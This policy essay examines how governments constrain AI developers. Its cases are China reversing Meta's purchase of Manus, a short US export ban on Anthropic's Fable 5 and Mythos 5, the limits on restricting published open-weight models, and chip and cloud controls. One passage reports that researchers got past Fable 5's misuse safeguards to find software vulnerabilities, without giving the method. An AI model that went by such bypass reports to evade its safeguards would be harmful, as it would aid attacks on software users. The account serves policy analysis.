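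Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls the case probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign AI acquisition under security review rules that took effect in 2021. The prohibition may deter other Chinese companies from selling to American buyers, and it may also lead founders to leave earlier. Gordon suggests that some will set up abroad from the start, so the government has no Beijing company to point to. They might still have family and investors in China, but officials would find it harder to claim that the technology was Chinese.

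### The export order against Anthropic

The American government's order of June 2026 concerned Anthropic, which had not tried to leave. On 9 June, the company released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

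Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting both versions to any destination or any foreign national, wherever they were. In his letter, he warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

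The order reached people inside the United States because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the technology never crosses a border. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, to comply. Press accounts differ on who lost access, with some describing an order to suspend the models altogether and others mentioning only foreigners. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. An internet address may show a customer's location,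 but it doesn't show nationality.

Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic disagreed with the order but did not challenge it in court before the government withdrew it.

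Anthropic had no useful exit. The order applied to every destination, so serving customers from Ireland or Japan would have violated it just as serving them from California would. The government's powers to block a departure would also have stopped Anthropic from moving its chips and weights elsewhere. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day, so even a company with somewhere better to go could hardly have moved in time.

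Customers had more choice, since they could use Opus 4.8 or go to a rival. Anthropic tested several other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that some less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify all of them. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

If these tests are right, the order tightly restricted Anthropic but did little to stop the activity that had prompted it, because anyone could find those weaknesses with another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The tests also cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. The government may have worried about what a determined attacker could get Mythos 5 to do, since Anthropic considers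 it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's staff and government officials talked daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter, which also restored access for foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both versions, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July.

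Anthropic had to change the product first. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said that this blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June set out continuing obligations, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on procedures for current and future models. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models for testing, and the computing power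 to test them.

The sanction lasted 18 days, but the commitments it produced have no end date. The threat of another order may have more effect than the first order did, because Anthropic knows how quickly the government can act and what a shutdown costs. Other developers know this too. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Altman complained that the process was not ideal, but the company complied without a formal order.

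This speed is worrying for anyone who values exit as protection against bad overseers. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It received a letter with few details and had to switch off a product used by hundreds of millions of people before it could answer. If the government was wrong about the danger, Anthropic could only try to persuade it otherwise. Foreign customers had even less say, which is why some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*) and why Austria invited the company to Europe.

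### What held the companies

| | OpenAI | Manus | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | California's attorney general | Chinese investment and security officials | US Department of Commerce |
| Exit | Move to another state, which the company denied planning | Move to Singapore, then a sale to Meta | None that would have escaped the order |
| Hold that remained | Power to challenge the restructuring, later a duty to give notice | Founders, investors and the project's Chinese origins | Export law covering every destination and foreign national |
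| Result | Restructuring went ahead, with a qualified promise to stay | Sale undone, company independent again | Models withdrawn for everyone, then restored on conditions |

The national governments had much more power over companies than California did. China reversed a sale after the company had left, and the United States shut down a product overnight. Bonta had strong leverage only while OpenAI needed something from him. If OpenAI announced a move to Texas next year, he would have three weeks and a right to ask questions. This fits the argument that the largest American developers can't easily leave the country but can move within it.

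The three overseers were also trying to control different things. China wanted to keep a technology and its developers out of an American company, so it mattered that the founders came when officials summoned them. The United States wanted to control who used a model, and could do so through the company that ran it. Neither approach would necessarily have worked for the other purpose. Summoning Anthropic's founders would not have kept Fable 5 from a foreign spy who already had access, and an order to switch off Manus's product would not by itself have returned the company to its old investors.

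Manus had the weakest formal tie to its overseer, since its parent company, headquarters and staff were all outside China. The case suggests that a company's official address doesn't reliably show who can still punish it. However, Manus also drew unusual attention by selling itself to one of the largest American technology companies. The Chinese government might have ignored a less famous start-up that moved to Singapore and stayed independent.

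### Companies that never make the news

These cases are well known because a company and a government came into open conflict, so they are a poor sample of what usually happens when a company dislikes a rule. Statisticians call this selection bias, which distorts a sample when cases get into it for a reason connected with the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 AI start-ups object to a new rule. Sixty comply. Fifteen move abroad quietly, and another 20 never open in the country because their founders set up elsewhere from the start. The remaining five try to leave after they have become famous, and the government stops four of them. Of the 40 companies that tried to avoid the rule, 36 succeeded, or 90%. But newspapers cover only the five famous ones, and report that exit fails 80% of the time.

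News coverage can also make departure seem more common than it is. A threat to leave makes a better story than a decision to stay, and the 60 companies that complied get no coverage either. Someone who reads only about threats may not realize that most companies have never considered leaving.

Companies that start elsewhere are especially easy to miss. If a Chinese engineer founds her company in Singapore because of what happened to Manus, the company never moves and no official loses a case, so a list of relocations would leave it out. A researcher could look for this effect by comparing where founders from China registered new AI companies before and after April 2026, but some would have gone abroad anyway for chips, customers or investors.

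Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that 40 of 147 companies (27%) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. But the count includes every kind of technology company, and many of them probably moved to be near American investors and customers. It also leaves out companies that never reached $1 billion, so it can't show how often an ordinary start-up moves.

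A count for AI would need to separate the reasons for moving and record more than headquarters. A list of headquarters would count Manus as having escaped in July 2025, but would miss a developer that kept its office in San Francisco and put all its new data centres in the Gulf. A more useful count would compare companies just above and just below the size at which a rule begins to apply, recording where they train their models, where their senior researchers live and which products they withhold. Economists used a similar comparison to study the global minimum tax.

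Even a perfect count would miss rules that legislators dropped because they feared an exit. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had warned the bill's author that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, though his stated objection was that the bill singled out large models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. If fear of losing companies contributed to the veto, the possibility of exit weakened California's rules without any company having to leave.

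## Whether restrictions can follow published model weights

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived because customers used the model through online services that the company could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order three days later would have achieved much less, because anyone with a copy could have kept using the model even after the company closed its own service.

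### What publication takes away from the developer

When Ruth joins a rival, she stops working for her old employer and only one new employer gains her skills, and officials could still summon Manus's founders after the company left China. Neither limit applies to a copied model. Copying leaves the original in place and requires little more than the time the download takes, and each copy can be copied again. An overseer has no one to summon who controls all the copies.

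Publishing a model's weights also ends powers that a developer has over a closed model, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. The developer of a closed model can suspend an abusive customer, search its records for misuse, add a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a copy that runs on someone else's machine. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the publisher has to find violators and sue them to enforce it.

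If a publisher stops releasing new versions, the copies already published fall behind within months and lose value. But that matters little for some harmful purposes, because a model that could write a convincing fraudulent email in 2025 can still write one today.

### Publishers, hosts, businesses and private users

An overseer can still punish several kinds of people and companies after publication, but each sanction leaves some use of the model untouched.

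| Target | Sanctions that can still bind | What continues anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Fines, dismissals, limits on future releases | Every copy already downloaded |
| Host | Removal orders, fines, loss of payment services | Copies on other hosts and private machines |
| Business that deploys the model | Loss of contracts or licences, product bans, liability for harm | Use by businesses in other countries, or by those that conceal which model they run |
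| Private user | Prosecution for a particular harmful act | Most use that leaves no public trace |

A publisher that uses its own name is easy to catch, so a fine slightly larger than its gain from publishing should deter it. But this works only if the publisher has something to lose that the overseer can take away. The Chinese developer Zhipu is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. Zhipu still published its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, and anyone, including Americans, could download it.

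Private users are hard to detect, and few penalties are harsh enough to deter people the police almost never catch. Lawmakers can make detection easier by punishing the public part of the conduct. The Take It Down Act, a US law enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and prosecutors don't need to know which model produced the image.

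### What happened after Civitai's ban

The best-documented attempt to restrict models after publication involved Civitai, a website where people share models that generate images. Many of these are adapters, small files that specialise a general image model in one subject or style. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of the 221,304 items it surveyed on the site, about 15%, imitated real people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 such models across Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women.

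Civitai restricted content showing real people in two steps in spring 2025, both under pressure from payment companies. It first stopped people from earning money on this content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

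Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later reported that more than 5,000 of the models had reappeared on Hugging Face. The count excludes any such models on Hugging Face that Civitai had not previously hosted. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* gives a similar number, but it relies on 404 Media's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

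The 5,000 models found on a single host equal about 14% of the roughly 35,000 in the Oxford study. The true leakage rate is probably higher, because this figure leaves out other hosts and private copies. It also counts files rather than the images made with them, so if users saved the most popular models, much more than 14% of the activity could have continued.

The ban still had some effect. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* predicted that it would remove every model in the study from Civitai, where a casual visitor was most likely to find one. But a host can only remove models from its own site. Months later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that one model of a celebrity had been on Hugging Face for almost five months.

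Hosts also vary in how much they want to help. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Civitai's staff told an artist that his complaint about a model of his style had prompted users to make many more models of it. It also describes small sites that refuse to remove even illegal material. A duty that binds only the large, respectable hosts may push the worst models onto these smaller sites.

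### Chinese models inside American companies

Restrictions can reach businesses more easily than private users because businesses have customers, contracts and known addresses. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the report's examples as Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that companies of all sizes were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

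Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on computers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

The US government therefore could not stop Airbnb's assistant by punishing Alibaba, because Airbnb already has the model's files and needs nothing more from Alibaba. The government could instead ban Airbnb from using the model, and Airbnb would find the ban hard to avoid because it has offices and customers in the United States.

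The chairmen warn that if Chinese models become entrenched, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. They cite as precedent the Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment that Congress spent $5 billion to replace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can rename a model, adapt it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

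The comparison with Huawei is weaker on replacement costs, because a company can install a different model remotely, while someone has to climb a tower to replace a radio. The chairmen say that replacing these models can take months of work, a serious burden but a much smaller one than rebuilding a phone network. Most of the expense might come from finding the models.

Two of the report's 12 recommendations respond to these problems. One would ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The other would help officials enforce the ban by creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Suppose a contractor earns $2 million a year in profit from federal work and saves $500,000 a year by using a Chinese model. The contractor would give up the model to keep the federal work, but a company with no federal customers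 would lose nothing by continuing to use the model.

The government has so far avoided a general ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reported in July that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings instead. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October officials had not added any developer to the Entity List for distilling American models. Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would do little about models Americans had already downloaded, though it could make it harder for the developer to get chips.

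### Whether users who lose a closed model switch to an open one

The June order against Anthropic is a rough test of whether restricting closed models sends customers to open ones. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) summarises an AFP report that businesses became more interested in open models afterwards, including Chinese ones. Shen's *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026) described the shutdown as an opening for Zhipu. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reported that many politicians in Europe responded by calling for more support for Mistral.

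Anthropic's revenue shows no sign that interest in alternatives led to a large loss of customers. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to *Financial Times* figures quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Revenue might have grown faster without the order. Customers had little reason to leave quickly, since they could still use Anthropic's older models and Fable 5 returned after 18 days.

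Usage figures seem to suggest the opposite. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Google received the most requests for 51 weeks, until the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August. Eight of the ten most used models that month, by volume of text, had open weights. However, developers on OpenRouter can change models more easily than most businesses can, and the low price of open models could explain the shift without government help.

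A longer cut-off might have a larger effect, because many customers already have an alternative. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 71% of developers used closed models and 50% used both closed and open ones, so about seven in ten users of closed models were already using an open one. Moving a finished product to an open model is harder. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into production than a closed one. Mozilla attributes this gap to poor tools rather than to the models' abilities.

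### How much time a restriction buys

The effect of restricting a closed model also depends on how soon someone publishes an equally capable open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

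These figures leave out models that companies have not released, so open models trail the best private ones by longer than the figures show. The lag also depends on the measure. Mozilla put the general lag at about four months in September, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one for skills used in cyberattacks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests for models of every period, because each test reflects the time when it was designed.

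Even if the government had never lifted its order against Fable 5, the order would have denied people that level of general ability for less than five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, was available for anyone to download 145 days after the order. The order might have kept Fable 5's level of cybersecurity ability from attackers for longer, since open models are further behind in that area.

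A few months can still be valuable if people use them well. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted partners because it could write complete programs for exploiting software flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. The analysis comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but an American government test centre also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model for cyberattacks.

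Defenders still have to repair the flaws they find. If they have 1,000 serious flaws to repair and fix five a day, a lead of 93 days lets them repair 465, while six months lets them repair about 900. The same restriction therefore helps a country more if it repairs its software quickly.

Restrictions can also change the lag. The House chairmen say Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Tighter access to closed models would make that harder and could lengthen the lag. But if customers who lost access moved to open models, open-model developers might earn more and improve their models faster.

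### What open publication offers

Supporters of open weights value some of the same features that make sanctions difficult. A hospital or company with its own copy of a model can keep its data on its own machines and adapt the model to its work. The copy also gives it a form of exit from the developer, and it doesn't need a foreign government's permission to use the model. European politicians worried about depending on such permission after the June order.

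Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, gives several examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis on their phones without a signal. A Swiss public consortium published its model with the training data and code, so outside researchers can study how it was made.

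Open models can also cost less. In Mozilla's comparison, one scored two points below Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Open models can help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge even for GLM-5.3. A small company that could never have joined Anthropic's group of trusted partners can use GLM-5.3 to look for weaknesses in its own software.

### Limits before publication, duties afterwards, or resilience

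People who want limits before publication argue that an overseer can't prevent every copy after that point. A regulator could test models for dangerous abilities before release and delay or forbid the release of any that fail. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. Once such a model is public, an overseer can only react to what people do with it.

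American policy has moved in a different direction. In August the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption would cover the kind of release that is hardest to reverse. But in July, companies including Nvidia, Palantir and Meta had warned that "premature restrictions" would drive users to Chinese models, according to Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. Nvidia profits when more people run models, whoever made them, but the lag figures give the warning some support. If the United States had stopped all publication of American model weights in December, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was better than any American open model.

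Duties on hosts and businesses don't require China's agreement. A host can remove models made for abuse, and a company can be liable for what its product does regardless of who trained the model inside it. But these duties do little about people who already have copies, or about criminals and foreign spies, who have no licence or government contract to lose.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected. Resilience means being able to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model contributed to it. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack without knowing whether the attacker used a closed or an open model. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute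 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that attempts to stop models from spreading are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies.

Building resilience is slow and expensive, and the people who must pay for it are often not those who published the model. A small hospital may take years to replace old software, while open models trail closed ones by months. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, so they disagree with supporters of limits partly about how to use it.

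The best response probably depends on the harm. Temporary limits and faster repairs work well together against software flaws, because a repaired flaw stays repaired even after every attacker has the model. No such repair protects a woman whose face someone has copied into an image model, so she depends more on hosts removing the model and on the prosecution of people who publish the images. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even a few months of public access might be too long. This risk is the strongest argument for limits before publication, but they would have to cover Chinese developers as well as American ones.

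## Whether control of chips and computing power keeps sanctions binding

Anyone can run a published model without permission, but a company that wants to train its successor, or serve a model to millions of people, needs thousands of advanced chips. Only a few companies can make those chips, and most are in the United States or countries friendly to it. A government that controlled the supply could lower W, the value of the best alternative, at every venue at once. Chips are therefore the leading candidate for a chokepoint in AI.

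### From lithography machines to data centres

Several companies handle an AI chip before anyone can train a model on it. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits and sends the plans to a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto the surface. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it, and each can cost more than $200 million. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Server makers then assemble the finished chips into racks for data centres.

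The shares below are approximate and date from late 2025 or early 2026.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | All extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced processors |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all high-bandwidth memory |
| Design | Nvidia | About 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon designing much of the rest |
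| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Just over 60% of spending on rented computing |

US export controls can apply to foreign companies as well as to American ones like Nvidia. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can cover a chip made abroad if the factory used American technology, as nearly every advanced factory does. The US government used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. To restrict ASML's sales, it has relied more on the Dutch government, which has never let the company ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

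Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people:

- It is detectable, because large data centres need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide.
- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse a particular buyer, and a chip in one company's data centre is not available to anyone else.
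- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and calculate how many operations they can perform.
- Its supply is concentrated in a few companies.

An algorithm has hardly any of these properties. Ruth can take one to a rival in her head, which she can't do with ten thousand chips. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls on computing power can invade privacy and concentrate power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, so the controls would miss anyone who can do harm with a few chips.

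### How a cloud provider could enforce a sanction

Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider, so a regulator could ask the provider to enforce its rules. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare this with aviation, where airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people. Suppose a regulator bars a developer from training large models for a year because it released one without safety tests. Enforcement might work as follows:

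1. The provider checks the identity of anyone who wants to rent a large number of chips, including who owns the company, so that the developer can't return under another name.
2. It records how many chips each customer uses and for how long. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 30 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 10^25 operations.
3. It works out whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, which use the hardware in different ways.
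4. If the developer is training a large model, the provider cuts it off and tells the regulator.

Heim and colleagues think providers could do most of this without reading customers' code or data, because they already collect much of the information for billing. But providers cannot yet tell which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. They could therefore enforce a ban on large training runs much more easily than an order to test a model properly.

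Cutting off a company's cloud access can take effect within hours, whereas a ban on chip sales leaves the company with the hardware it already has. But some of the largest developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself, but a company is unlikely to cut itself off, so the regulator would need its own inspectors. A developer might also divide its work among providers. If five providers each supply 2 × 10^24 operations, none of them can detect the full run of 10^25 operations unless they share their records.

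The power to cut off computing can also be used against a company that has done nothing wrong. Hegseth's order to military contractors, for example, could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon's and Google's computers. Any system of cut-offs would need a fast appeals process, since a developer that loses its computers for two months may fall behind even if it wins its appeal.

Heim and colleagues worry most that AI work will migrate to countries with less oversight unless many governments adopt the scheme together. A customer can rent chips abroad without moving its staff or office, so c, the cost of moving, is close to zero. Strict checks could also make American providers less attractive to foreign customers, especially governments. If those customers left, the US government would know less about their work than before.

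Control over chips is a partial solution. A provider in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's best chips needs permission from the American government, which can require the provider to check its customers in return. European ports similarly hold foreign ships to a standard whatever flag they fly. Chip controls would not affect a provider that buys its chips elsewhere.

### Which duties are law

The American scheme that Heim and colleagues used as their case study came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which called for American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to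 identify customers who rented enough power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing.

Providers do have duties under broader laws. American sanctions law forbids them to serve anyone whose property the Treasury has blocked. The Commerce Department also said in May 2025 that a provider may need an export licence if it knows a customer will train a model for certain foreign military or weapons purposes. This licence requirement is much narrower than a duty to check every customer, because it depends on what the provider knows, and a provider that asks few questions learns little about its customers.

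California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act use computing power as a threshold, putting duties on the developer once a model's training passes a set number of operations. The number is 10^26 in California and 10^25 for the Act's strictest tier. Neither law makes the cloud provider responsible for stopping the training.

American export rules are also changing quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) discusses a new interim final rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule came amid a scandal over Nvidia and China that led to the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly losing his job.

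### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there anyway. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. If many of the chips are newer and more efficient, their total computing power is greater than that of a million H100s.

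That is far more than an earlier estimate suggested. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods, and both try to reconstruct a trade that its participants hide. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

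These quantities complicate Redwood Research's argument that smuggling is too small to help a frontier developer leave the United States. A million chips would be enough for a very large data centre, but they reached China over several years and presumably went to many buyers. A developer that left would need its chips quickly and in one place.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad, which American export controls have generally allowed. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described an Indonesian data centre with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H100, whose customer was a Shanghai start-up. Nobody has published a reliable total for such rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was still mapping the practice in August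 2026. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that drew attention to the loophole.

Rented computing power is harder to count than smuggled chips because the rented chips are where their paperwork says they are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs something like customer checks to learn how Chinese companies use this computing power and to enforce its existing rules.

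### What Huawei can supply

A chokepoint also fails if someone develops an alternative, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the most likely to do so. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will still produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, based on the number of chips each company makes and what each chip can do.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, allows a more concrete comparison. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much computing equipment they could cool. They used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. They concluded that the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of an H100's performance, and 8,000 older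 chips.

Together these match about 81,000 H100s, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and together they would have only about 60% of Colossus 2's capacity.

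Huawei's own chip supply has depended partly on evading export controls. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Gregory Allen reports that TSMC made more than two million processors for Huawei's Ascend chips despite the ban, because Huawei ordered through other companies. A manufacturer, like a cloud provider, can break a sanction unintentionally if it does not know who its real customer is.

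High-bandwidth memory is now Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, but by 2028 Nvidia should still have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

A ban on chips would probably bind a single developer in, say, Singapore more tightly than the existing controls bind China, which has its own chip industry and a huge market that attracts smugglers. A lone developer would have neither, and Huawei has few chips to spare for buyers outside China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company shelved plans to sell AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand at home.

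### The bills before Congress

Congress is trying to close several of these gaps through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders agreed to include three chip bills, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. None of the three bills was law by 5 December.

| Bill | What it would do |
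|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules |

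The separate Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to the remote use of restricted chips.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is at most about 200 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. A slow reply proves less because an ordinary network delay could explain it, so an inspector would have to investigate.

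The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the proposed chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its tracking software, which can support government audits.

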